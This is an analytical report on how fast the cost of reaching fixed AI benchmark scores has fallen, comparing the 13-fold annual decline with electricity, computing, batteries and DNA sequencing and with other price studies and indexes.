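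A limit of this kind would also affect performance levels that are already cheap, whatever their age. If an old level still costs 10 cents per question, its cost should keep falling quickly if the limit is the main cause, but fall more slowly if age itself matters. The most convincing explanations here seem to be the oversized first model and its high reasoning effort, with a temporary premium adding to the effect.

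### Projecting the cost of a new capability

Suppose a model reaches a new score today at a cost of $10 per question. The table compares a constant 13-fold annual decline with one that slows evenly for two years and then continues at 4.7-fold a year:

| Time from today | Cost at a constant rate | Cost with a slowing rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 77 cents | 27 cents |
| 2 years | 5.9 cents | 2.9 cents |
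| 3 years | 0.46 cents | 0.61 cents |
| 5 years | 0.003 cents | 0.03 cents |

The constant rate gives a higher cost than the slowing rate for the first two years and eight months, and a lower cost after that. By the fifth year, its estimate is about a tenth as high. The later figures are the least reliable, because no level on these benchmarks could have more than about four years of data, and it is only a guess that the rate stays at 4.7-fold.

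For a capability that is already two years old, a 4.7-fold annual fall in price is the better starting point. A company that now pays $1,000 a month for such work could expect to pay about $210 a month for the same amount after one year, compared with $77 at the headline rate.

Individual cases can depart far from the projection, as the drop from o3 to Luna shows. On the slowing path, the cost falls 136-fold over 18 months, from 30 cents to 0.22 cents. Luna would have cost about 0.2 cents before its July price cut, close to the projection, but the cut took it to 0.04 cents. On FrontierMath, the cost fell more slowly than projected, and a buyer who had budgeted for a rapid fall in 2025 would have waited until mid-2026 to see one.

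## Comparing the decline with electricity, computing, batteries and DNA sequencing

Roodman and Bye compare AI's falling cost with the price histories of four older technologies. By their figures, AI's cost fell 54 times faster than the price of electricity did in the century to 1973. It also fell 18 times faster than the price of lithium batteries, six times faster than that of computing and four times faster than that of DNA sequencing. Their summary doesn't define "times faster" or name the sources of the older data, but simple arithmetic shows what the phrase means, and published figures reproduce three of the four ratios.

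### What "times faster" means

The ratios cannot have been calculated by dividing AI's annual factor of decline by that of each other technology. AI's cost fell 13-fold a year, so a ratio of 18 for batteries would mean their cost was divided by 13 ÷ 18, or 0.72, each year. Dividing by 0.72 raises a cost, so batteries would have become 38% more expensive every year. Likewise, the price of electricity would have quadrupled every year.

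Annual percentages are not a good way to compare the declines either. TechSpot reports that the cost of lithium batteries fell about 100-fold between 1991 and 2024, which is 13% a year. AI's cost fell 92% a year, only seven times as much. The ratio also depends on the length of the period. Measured quarterly, the same declines are 47% for AI and 3.4% for batteries, which differ by a factor of 14.

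Log rates give the reported figure, whatever the period:

battery log rate = ln 100 ÷ 33 years = 0.14 a year

AI log rate ÷ battery log rate = 2.56 ÷ 0.14 = 18

"18 times faster" therefore means that the cost of AI falls by the same proportion in an eighteenth of the time. Batteries took 33 years to become 100 times cheaper. At a 13-fold fall per year, a fixed level of AI performance becomes 100 times cheaper in under 22 months.

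The economist Nordhaus (2001) found in *The Progress of Computing* that the computer power a given amount of money buys grew by an average of 55% a year from 1940 to 2001. That is a log rate of ln 1.55, or 0.44, and AI's is just under six times as high. Over 61 years, growth of 55% a year multiplies to about 400 billion, which agrees with TechSpot's description of a fall of "hundreds of billions of times" from 1940. TechSpot also says that the computing data end in 2001, so Roodman and Emberson very probably used Nordhaus's figures.

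For DNA sequencing, the usual source is a series from NHGRI, the US government's genome research institute. Wetterstrand and LoTempio, in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, list the cost of sequencing a human-sized genome at $95.3 million in September 2001 and $562 in May 2022, a decline by a factor of about 170,000.

The table's electricity entry is worked backwards from the reported ratio of 54, because no comparable figure is available. The other ratios are calculated from unrounded log rates.

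| Technology | Period | Total fall in cost | Log rate per year | AI's log rate divided by this one | Reported ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 2001–2022 | 170,000-fold | 0.58 | 4.4 | 4 |
| Computing | 1940–2001 | 400 billion-fold | 0.44 | 5.9 | 6 |
| Lithium batteries | 1991–2024 | 100-fold | 0.14 | 18.4 | 18 |
| Electricity | Century to 1973 | About 115-fold (implied) | 0.047 (implied) | – | 54 |

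### Series that stop in 1973 and 2001

If anything, the early end dates probably make AI's lead look smaller than it is. The electricity series stops in 1973, the year the oil crisis began, and electricity became more expensive afterward. If its price had stayed at the 1973 level for another 50 years, the ratio would have risen from 54 to 81.

Adjusting for inflation could move the electricity ratio the other way. Roodman and Bye do not say whether they adjusted the old prices. If they did not, removing inflation of 1% a year from both series would barely change AI's log rate but would raise electricity's from 0.047 to 0.057, lowering the ratio to 45. Any ratio to such a slow decline is sensitive to small corrections like this.

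Newer data on computing lead to much the same result as the older data. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023, after inflation. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, offers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the company's P100 did in 2016, which is also growth of about 49% a year. AI's ratio against this rate is 6.4. Neither the older nor the newer data cover 2001 to 2016, and the newer data cover only specialised chips rather than all computing.

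The starting date has a larger effect. Roodman and Emberson started the computing series in 1940, so they compared AI with computing's fast period. Nordhaus found only about a tenfold improvement in the century before the Second World War. A series starting in 1900 would show growth of just over 30% a year, and AI's ratio would be about nine.

The unit of computing matters about as much. AI Impacts, a research group that collects data on technological trends, estimates that instructions per second per dollar have improved tenfold about every five years since the 1940s. For floating-point operations, the arithmetic on decimal numbers common in scientific work, its estimate is 7.7 years. AI's ratio is 5.6 on the first measure and 8.6 on the second.

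The battery comparison also seems to use a high estimate of how far costs fell. In a personal blog post, *Ode to relentless engineering*, Duraisamy (2026) puts lithium-ion cells at thousands of dollars per kilowatt-hour in the early 1990s and under $100 in 2024. Duraisamy describes the decline as one to two orders of magnitude, depending on the dates and on whether one counts cells or complete packs. A 100-fold fall is the top of that range. With a tenfold fall over the same 33 years, AI's ratio would double to 37. The cost of electric car packs fell by about 90% from 2008 to 2023, and that faster decline gives a ratio of 17.

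### Three years against two decades

A more serious problem is that the benchmark data for AI cover only three years, and even the rougher evidence goes back only to 2021, while the other series cover 20 to 100 years. A technology can have a few very fast years in a long and mostly slower history, as DNA sequencing did.

| Period | Cost of a genome at start and end | Annual factor | AI's log rate divided by this one |
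|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 – October 2007 | $95.3 million to $7.1 million | 1.5 | 6.0 |
| October 2007 – October 2008 | $7.1 million to $343,000 | 21 | 0.8 |
| April 2007 – April 2010 | $9.0 million to $31,500 | 6.6 | 1.4 |
| April 2012 – April 2015 | $5,900 to $4,200 | 1.1 | 23 |

In the year to October 2008, the cost of sequencing fell faster than AI's average of 13-fold a year, which is equivalent to 47% a quarter. The quarterly falls in sequencing cost were 57%, 56%, 44% and 54%. In its fastest three-year decline, the cost of sequencing a genome fell 287-fold. At 13-fold a year, the cost of a fixed level of AI performance would fall about 2,200-fold in three years, which is 1.4 times as fast on a log scale, rather than four times.

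Part of the 2008 drop may reflect a change in what the series measures. In January 2008, NHGRI's sequencing centres switched to a new generation of machines, which read many short pieces of DNA at once. For costs from that date, NHGRI assumes that scientists already have a reference genome to compare the pieces with. Assembling a genome without one would take more sequencing. But NHGRI also assumes that the new machines must cover each stretch of DNA 30 times, compared with six times for the old ones, which raises the later costs. The new machines must account for most of the drop.

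Comparing DNA sequencing's best year with AI's average also understates how fast AI costs can fall. The cost of achieving a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it. If Roodman and Bye's estimates of the slowdown are right, that cost falls by a factor of 22 to 37 in the first year, slightly faster than the cost of sequencing fell in its best year. The AI figure is an average over many scores, whereas the year to October 2008 is the fastest in two decades of sequencing data.

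The history of DNA sequencing shows the risk of assuming that a fast decline in cost will continue. Extending the trend from the three years to April 2010 would have given a cost of $110 per genome by April 2013. The actual cost was $6,618, about 60 times as much, and it hardly changed between April 2012 and October 2014. Three years of AI data cannot show whether AI costs are also in a temporary period of fast decline.

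Even if the decline proves to be a burst, the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has already fallen a long way in three years. At its average rate, the cost of DNA sequencing took 13 years to fall as far, and the cost of computing took 17 to 18. If AI's cost stayed flat for the next ten years, its average rate of decline since 2023 would still match that of DNA sequencing over two decades.

### A test score against a physical unit

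A kilowatt-hour could do the same physical work in 1973 as in 1900, but people got much more out of it because engineers had built better lamps and motors. The price of electricity doesn't reflect those improvements. If the price of a kilowatt-hour halves while new lamps give five times as much light for the same power, the price of light falls tenfold.

The cost of a fixed level of AI performance resembles the price of light, since both are prices for a finished service. It falls when chips get cheaper, and also when models get smaller or need shorter chains of reasoning to reach a correct answer. The price per kilowatt-hour is the price of an input, so comparing AI with it makes AI's lead in falling costs look larger than a comparison with another service would.

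Nordhaus's computing series has the same limitation. According to AI Impacts, it measures machines in "standard operations", a weighted mixture of additions and multiplications. If a programmer found a way to prepare a payroll with a tenth of the operations, the payroll would become ten times cheaper, but the series would not change. A fairer comparison for AI would be the cost of completing a fixed task on a computer, including any savings from better software.

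The chips used for AI have become cheaper for a given level of performance at about the pace that computers did from 1940 to 2001. Their log rate is 0.40, slightly below the 0.44 that Nordhaus found for computers over that period. If AI companies passed on all the savings from chips, cheaper chips would account for only about a sixth of the decline in the cost of a fixed level of AI performance. The rest would have to come from better models, more efficient use of the chips and thinner profit margins. This split is rough because Epoch AI's chip figures use the peak speeds on specification sheets.

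DNA sequencing is the closest match of the four. A genome is a finished product, and NHGRI requires a minimum accuracy, originally an error rate of no more than 1% for each base, or letter, of the sequence. Better chemistry, faster machines and cheaper labour all count towards the fall in cost. The comparison favours AI in one respect, because Roodman and Emberson use sellers' prices, which also fall when profit margins shrink. NHGRI instead adds up what the sequencing centres spend, including labour, equipment and overheads, and tries to correct for large subsidies. In the extreme case, where margins shrank so much that AI's underlying costs fell only sixfold a year, the ratio to DNA sequencing would drop from 4.4 to 3.1.

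A benchmark score is also less general than a physical unit. A buyer can use a kilowatt-hour for anything that runs on electricity, but a chess move or an answer to a physics question has little use outside the test. The comparison works only to the extent that the cost of useful work falls along with the cost of benchmark answers.

### How much of the claim holds

Even allowing for all of these objections, AI's cost fell faster on average than the costs of the four technologies, as long as the claim is about fixed scores on tests like these. AI's cost fell about 2,200-fold in three years by Epoch AI's measure. At DNA sequencing's average rate, it would have fallen less than sixfold. The lucky scores, price cuts and choices of trend line discussed earlier could not explain a difference that large. Even at the slower 4.7-fold annual rate for two-year-old performance levels, AI's cost falls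 about 2.6 times as fast as sequencing's did and 3.5 times as fast as computing's.

The exact multiples are much less certain. With reasonable choices of dates and units, the multiple ranges from 5.6 to 9 for computing and from 17 to 37 for batteries. The multiple of 54 for electricity would change a lot with a small change in electricity's rate of decline, which is under 5% a year.

Epoch AI has worded its conclusion in several ways, some more defensible than others. The online description of Roodman's full report says that AI's cost fell faster than the cost of electricity, compute, batteries or DNA sequencing "ever fell". Taken literally, that is wrong, because the cost of sequencing fell 21-fold in the year to October 2008. The claim is right only for averages over longer periods.

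The broadest version of the claim, in a passage that Tabarrok quotes from the report, is that AI's decline is faster than that of "any other transformative technology in history". Stewart repeats it in Epoch AI's newsletter. Roodman and Bye write more cautiously in the text of their summary that the decline "seems to be" faster, and they joke that nobody has good data on the price of the wheel. Four technologies are too few to support a statement about all of history, especially since three of the four series measure a physical unit or a raw input.

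To match the decline in the cost of an AI answer, another technology's cost would have to fall about 2,200-fold in three years. That is hard to imagine for a product made mostly of materials, such as a battery or a solar panel. Early electronic computing is a better candidate. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus reports a major break in the trend around the Second World War, and AI Impacts notes that the growth rates he found differed markedly between decades. An average from 1940 to 2001 could easily hide a few years in the 1940s when the cost of a calculation fell as fast as the cost of an AI answer has since 2023.

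## Checking the result against other measurements

Other researchers have measured the fall in AI prices with different data, and their estimates range from 1.07-fold to 900-fold a year. The estimates are mostly between 5-fold and 65-fold in studies that follow the cheapest model at a fixed score, as Roodman and Emberson did, and below 3-fold in indexes that average over the whole market.

### Studies that hold a score constant

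Epoch AI's March 2025 study priced tokens and covered six tests: MMLU, GPQA Diamond, two selections of competition mathematics, the coding test HumanEval, and Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. It found that the price of a fixed level of performance fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, a range that looks less extreme in the underlying data. The 900-fold rate is for matching GPT-4o's score of 53% on GPQA Diamond. The price of doing so fell just over 60-fold in seven months, from $7.50 per million tokens in May 2024 to 12 cents in December, when Microsoft released Phi 4. The annual rate assumes that the price would have kept falling at the same pace for another five months. The series uses prices from only four models.

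The fitted line also overstates how fast the price of matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond fell. It gives the better-known rate of 40-fold a year, but the actual price fell from $37.50 in March 2023 to 12 cents in December 2024, or about 27-fold a year.

*The Price of Progress*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, comes closest to Roodman and Emberson's method. It covers April 2024 to November 2025. The researchers recovered old token prices from archived web pages and took the lowest price that any provider charged. They multiplied these prices by the number of tokens each model had used in Epoch AI's tests, which gave the cost of running the whole benchmark. Then they fitted this equation:

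ln(cost) = constant + *b* × logit(score) + *c* × time

The logit of a score *s* is ln(*s* ÷ (1 − *s*)). It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where each extra point is harder to gain. The coefficient *c* is the yearly change in log cost at a constant score. For their main result, the researchers left out any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one.

| Benchmark | Annual factor, main sample | 90% confidence interval | Annual factor, all models |
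|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 | 2.4–11.5 | 3.8 |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 11.7 | 5.3–25.9 | 7.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 | 0.7–32 | 1.6 |

The Mock AIME result agrees well with Roodman and Emberson's 13-fold average. The GPQA Diamond result is lower, and its interval just excludes a 13-fold fall. The software result rests on only 13 data points and is compatible with rising costs, so it is weak evidence on whether programming tasks get cheaper as fast as answering exam questions does.

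Gundlach and colleagues also grouped the GPQA Diamond results by score. Costs fell 31-fold a year in the highest-scoring group and 1.7-fold in the lowest. Models had reached the high scores only recently, so this fits Roodman and Bye's finding that costs fall fastest at new performance levels.

Some of the fastest cost declines have been on programming tasks. WeirdML is a benchmark of 19 unusual machine-learning problems, for which a model writes code and improves it over several attempts. From mid-2023 to mid-2025, the cost of reaching a fixed score on it fell 65-fold a year, halving about every two months. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 cost about 60 cents per task. Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta released 18 months later, reached the same score for 0.14 cents per task.

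The 65-fold rate depends heavily on the method used to fit the line. Ordinary least squares, which assumes that the dates are exact and all the error is in the costs, gives 33-fold. The reverse assumption gives 146-fold. The ratio of the two slopes equals the share of the variation that the line explains, which is 70% here, so the choice of method matters more when the data fit a line poorly. On Aider Polyglot, a set of 225 coding exercises with a much shorter record, the same two methods give 31-fold and about 3,200-fold. The lower figures are the right ones to compare with *The Price of Progress*, which also used ordinary least squares.

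*Cost-of-Pass* estimates the cost of getting a correct answer. For each problem, it divides a model's cost per attempt by its probability of success, then takes the cheapest option from ten models and a human expert. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the resulting costs fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH-500 and 3.2-fold a year on the 2024 AIME.

These figures are hard to compare with the others because they include the cost of a human expert. Suppose an expert charges $15 per problem, and a model that costs 1 cent per problem can solve half of them. The average cost is about $7.50. Making the model ten times cheaper saves less than half a cent per problem, while enabling it to solve another tenth of the problems saves $1.50. The actual costs show the same effect. An AIME problem cost $14.67 when the choice was between GPT-4o mini and an expert, and $2.03 when it was between o3-mini and an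 expert. The 3.2-fold rate mostly measures how many more problems models could solve, so it is not evidence against a 13-fold fall in the cost of a fixed score.

Benjamin Dichter's August 2026 estimate for CatalystNeuro covers a wider range of work. It uses Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, in which multi-step agent tasks make up 34% of the score and coding 24%. Dichter found that the cost per task at a fixed index score had fallen about 30-fold in a year. Reaching one score cost $1.22 per task in February 2026 and 2.2 cents in August, a 56-fold drop in under six months. If GPT-5.6 Luna set the August price, OpenAI's July price cut accounts for a factor of five in that drop, leaving an 11-fold drop from other causes.

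This is the best evidence that the fast decline extends beyond short questions. Dichter also gives the example of a project to find out how often scientists reuse shared datasets, which requires a model to read about 10,000 papers. This cost a little over $100 in August, and the same quality of reading would have cost several thousand dollars at March prices. However, the index is an average, so two models with the same score can have different strengths. A cheap model that is good at science could match the score of an expensive one that is better at agent tasks, without being able to replace it.

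### Zhu's index for the whole market

Zhu set out to build the kind of index a statistical agency might publish, which has to represent the whole range of models on sale. The index covers January 2025 to July 2026 and uses list prices per million tokens, assuming three input tokens for every output token.

In November 2026, Zhu revised the estimated annual fall from about 10% to 7% for the same model (0.10 to 0.07 log points) and from 52% to 40% at constant capability (0.73 to 0.51 log points). Zhu has also withdrawn the first version's conclusion that the price of a completed task had stopped falling.

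The problem was in the final month's data. Zhu took the prices up to July 2026 from archived web pages, but took August's from live pages, which listed different models. Of the 295 listings in the July data, 286 were missing in August. The index dropped sharply that month, although the median price change was zero for the 203 models with a price in both months. The new version ends in July.

The 7% figure comes from comparing each model's price with its price a month earlier. A new model enters this comparison only in its second month, so the index leaves out any saving the model brings when it is released.

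For the 40% figure, Zhu needed a single measure of capability for models that had taken different tests. It comes from 4,605 scores of 782 models on 64 benchmarks, through this equation:

logit(score) = discrimination × (capability − difficulty) + error

Each benchmark has its own difficulty, and its own discrimination, which is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. A model's capability is the number that best fits all of its scores. Zhu then related prices to capability:

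ln(price) = constant + *β* × capability + month effect

The coefficient *β* measures how much price rises with capability among models in the same month. The month effects measure how the price of a given capability changes over time. Because *β* also changes, Zhu fitted the equation to 13 months of data at a time and joined the latest monthly change from each fit into one series.

The change in the index has two parts:

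price change at constant capability = change in average log price − *β* × change in average capability

Average list prices per token rose by 0.07 log points a year. But the average model on sale became 1.46 standard deviations more capable over the 18 months, an improvement worth 0.58 log points a year at the prices buyers paid for capability. Subtracting 0.58 from 0.07 gives −0.51, so prices adjusted for capability fell by 0.51 log points a year.

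Most of the decline came in a few months when cheap, capable models arrived. February and September 2025 together account for half of it. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini entered the data in February, and the small versions of GPT-5 entered in September. The index did not fall from January to July 2026.

The 95% confidence interval for the estimate of 0.51 is wide, from 0.11 to 0.89, which means a fall of between 1.1-fold and 2.4-fold a year. Two other ways of handling errors in the capability estimates give central figures of 0.75 and 0.89. An OECD index that Zhu cites fell by about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025, or 2.4-fold a year.

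### Why suspect benchmarks change the index

Zhu uses ten benchmarks, called anchors, to put older and newer models on one scale. If newer models had trained on an anchor's questions, they would score higher on it than their results on other tests predict. To check for this, Zhu compared models from different years that had the same estimated capability. Nine anchors allowed the comparison, and on six of them scores differed by year. Training on the questions could explain this, but so could other changes, such as developers training more heavily for certain kinds of question.

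Removing the six anchors hardly changed the order of the models, with a rank correlation of 0.998, yet it slowed the measured decline:

| Treatment of errors in capability | Log rate with all ten anchors | Log rate without the six |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated random draws of capability (Zhu's planned method) | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Estimates adjusted for their likely error | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Estimates taken as exact | 0.89 | 0.38 |

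The reduction of 0.17 found with the planned method could be due to chance. The rate falls by more than half with the other two methods, and their confidence intervals exclude zero.

Two scales can rank models in the same order and still give different rates of price decline. In an invented example, a weak model costs $1 in January and a strong one costs $4. A year later, a new model costs $1, and its capability is between the other two on both scales. If it lies 80% of the way from the weak model to the strong one on the first scale, Zhu's equation implies that its capability would have cost about $3 in January, so the price has fallen by about 67%. If it lies only 40% of the way on the second scale, its capability would have cost about $1.74, so the price has fallen by about 43%.

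In Zhu's data, removing the anchors barely changed the average gain in capability but roughly halved *β*, the price difference associated with a given difference in capability, so the same gain was worth much less money. A method based on fixed scores does not depend on the size of these capability differences, though contamination can still distort its results.

### The withdrawn result on completed tasks

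Zhu estimated the price of a completed task by multiplying each model's token price by the number of output tokens it used on a fixed set of tests. Artificial Analysis had measured the token counts only once, in July or August 2026, and Zhu applied them to every earlier month. Two thirds of the observations therefore combine an older price with a later token count.

The estimates range from a fall of 0.58 log points a year to a rise of 0.79, depending on the months and the method, and every confidence interval includes zero. The series contains only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Roodman and Emberson's data between April 2025 and July 2026. Zhu concludes that the series cannot be used to test their 13-fold estimate. Mira's argument that the price of finished work falls much more slowly is still plausible, but the only figures that seemed to support it no longer do.

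### Why the answers differ

The table puts the main results on the same scale.

| Study | Period | Held constant | Unit priced | Annual factor | Log rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Emberson | 2023 to 2026 | Benchmark score | Question | 13 | 2.6 |
| Epoch AI, March 2025 | Late 2021 to early 2025 | Benchmark score | Million tokens | 9–900 | 2.2–6.8 |
| *The Price of Progress* | April 2024 to November 2025 | Benchmark score | Benchmark run | 5–12 | 1.5–2.5 |
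| WeirdML data | Mid-2023 to mid-2025 | Benchmark score | Task | 33–146 | 3.5–5.0 |
| *Cost-of-Pass*, mathematics | May 2024 to February 2025 | Correct answer from a model or an expert | Correct answer | 3.2–24.5 | 1.2–3.2 |
| CatalystNeuro | Year to August 2026 | Intelligence Index score | Task | 30 | 3.4 |
| Zhu, adjusted for quality | January 2025 to July 2026 | Estimated capability | Million tokens | 1.4–2.4 | 0.3–0.9 |
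| Zhu, same model | January 2025 to July 2026 | Model | Million tokens | 1.07 | 0.07 |
| *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* | 2020 to 2026 | Market tier | Million tokens | 1.6–1.9 | 0.4–0.6 |

The last study groups models into economy, mid-range and flagship tiers. Token prices halved every 1.1 years in the economy tier and every 1.55 years in the mid-range tier. These rates leave out most of the improvement in quality, because an economy model from 2026 is far better than one from 2023.

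Zhu's low figure is an average over all models, while most of the others follow the cheapest. That difference seems to explain little of the gap, because Zhu also tracked the lowest token price among the more capable models, and it didn't fall much faster. Among models above the median capability of January 2025, the lowest price fell 1.6-fold a year, more slowly than the average. Among those in the top quarter by the same standard, it fell 2.3-fold a year, slightly faster than the average.

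Pricing tokens instead of questions probably explains more of the gap. On the mix of input and output that Zhu uses, Phi 4 already cost 12 cents per million tokens in December 2024, while GPT-5.6 Luna costs 45 cents even after its price cut. The cheapest tokens have hardly become cheaper since 2024, but a buyer now gets a much better model for a similar price and may need far fewer tokens per answer. From o3 to Luna, output tokens fell 25-fold, which accounted for nearly half of the total saving on a logarithmic scale. An index of token prices doesn't include that part of the saving.

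None of the models that set a price record in the data for Epoch AI's March 2025 study was a reasoning model. The extra tokens that reasoning models use per answer therefore do not explain why the study's rates were higher than those Gundlach and colleagues found, although they give its use of token prices as one reason. Two other reasons they mention fit the data better. The Epoch AI study went back further, to a period when prices may have fallen unusually fast, and it had far fewer models per benchmark. Short series for newly reached scores, like the seven months behind the 900-fold rate, must also have raised the top of its range.

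Popular models may also get cheaper for their quality faster than other models. Zhu weights every listing equally, including models that hardly anyone uses. For 56 models with known usage on one marketplace in 2025, the quality-adjusted price fell about 7-fold a year without weights and about 22-fold when Zhu weighted the models by tokens sold. Both estimates have wide margins of error, and the sample is small and unrepresentative. But they suggest that the typical token sold got cheaper at roughly the pace Roodman and Emberson found, and the typical listing more slowly than that.

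*The Price of Progress* may have found a slower decline on GPQA Diamond because of how it treated reasoning. Zhu says Roodman and Emberson searched for the cheapest combination of model, reasoning setting and token budget for each score. Gundlach and colleagues mostly used one test result per model, which can overstate the cost of reaching lower scores. Their series also ends before the price cuts of summer 2026.

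Zhu's index was flat from January to July 2026, while Dichter found a 56-fold fall between February and August. Both could be right, because one very cheap model can sharply reduce the lowest cost without moving the average, and Luna's price cut came at the very end of July. But nobody has shown both patterns in the same data. It is also unclear how much of the difference between 5-fold and 13-fold comes from the period and how much from the method. Both teams have published their data, so someone could settle this by running each method on the other's models and dates.

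### Algorithms, hardware and competition

Gundlach and colleagues also tried to work out why costs fell. They used open models as a guide to technical progress, because competition between hosts should keep prices close to the cost of running the models. They divided the decline for open models by the improvement in hardware and credited the rest to better algorithms, a category in which they include better training data, distillation and more efficient model designs. They attributed the difference between the declines for open and closed models to competition reducing the closed models' profit margins.

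Closed models have no separate rate in their published results. Using the rate for all models instead gives this split:

| Source of the decline | GPQA Diamond, annual factor | OTIS Mock AIME, annual factor |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Competition | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Total | 5.3 | 11.7 |

The factors multiply to give the total. The estimated algorithm factor is about 3 on both benchmarks, and it depends little on the assumed rate of hardware improvement. The researchers assumed that a given amount of computing gets 30% cheaper each year. Using Epoch AI's newer estimate, a 49% annual gain in performance per dollar, would lower the algorithm factor only from 3.2 to 3.1.

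The estimate for competition is much weaker. It depends on the assumption that open and closed models improve equally fast for technical reasons, but closed developers may have found better ways to train models for mathematics. The 90% interval for open models on Mock AIME runs from 1.9-fold to 11.3-fold a year, so competition could have had almost no effect.

The same split could explain a 13-fold annual decline only if margins shrank implausibly fast. Algorithms (3-fold) and hardware (1.4-fold) together account for a 4.3-fold decline a year, so competition would have to contribute another 3-fold a year, or 27-fold over three years. MIRI's highest estimate of OpenAI's mark-up on GPT-4 was tenfold. Even if that entire mark-up had disappeared in three years, it would explain a decline of only about 2.2-fold a year. Algorithms would then have to contribute at least 4-fold a year at the cheapest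 end of the market, unless Roodman and Emberson's estimate is too high.

### Why the best models cost more to run

Although the cost of reaching any fixed score has fallen, the best available model has become more expensive to run. Gundlach and colleagues estimated the cost of running whichever model held the record at the time on each of their three benchmarks, and found that it rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. Each trend is based on only five to seven record-holders, so the exact rates are uncertain, though costs clearly rose.

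An invented example shows how both trends can occur together:

| Year | Best score available | Cost of the best score | Cost of a 60% score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| 2 | 75% | $0.50 | $0.01 |
| 3 | 85% | $2.50 | $0.001 |

Each year, the cost of scoring 60% falls by a factor of ten, while the cost of getting the best available score rises by a factor of five. The two costs are equal in the first year, but by the third the best score costs 2,500 times as much as the 60% score.

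The cost of achieving the record score rises because the best models are larger and reason for longer. Gundlach and colleagues give an example in which the token price falls tenfold but a one percent improvement requires 100 times as much computation, so the record score costs ten times as much as before. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at high effort on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract visual puzzles. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* found almost no downward trend even in the token prices of flagship models, and attributes this to the high prices of reasoning models.

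Higher spending also accounts for a large part of the progress on GPQA Diamond. Among models on the frontier of score and cost, the logit of the score rose by 1.30 a year, but at a constant cost it rose by only 0.68. A score of 50% would rise to 79% after a year at the faster rate and to 66% at the slower one. Spending mattered much less for mathematics and software, where record scores rose only 12 to 14% faster than scores adjusted for cost. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers improved those skills through reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error that does not directly make a model more expensive to run.

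In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Ben Cottier argues that if safety testers wait for prices to drop, they may discover a dangerous ability only when it is already widely available. Testing the newest models thoroughly is expensive, perhaps millions of dollars a year, but the same abilities soon become cheap enough for many people to use.
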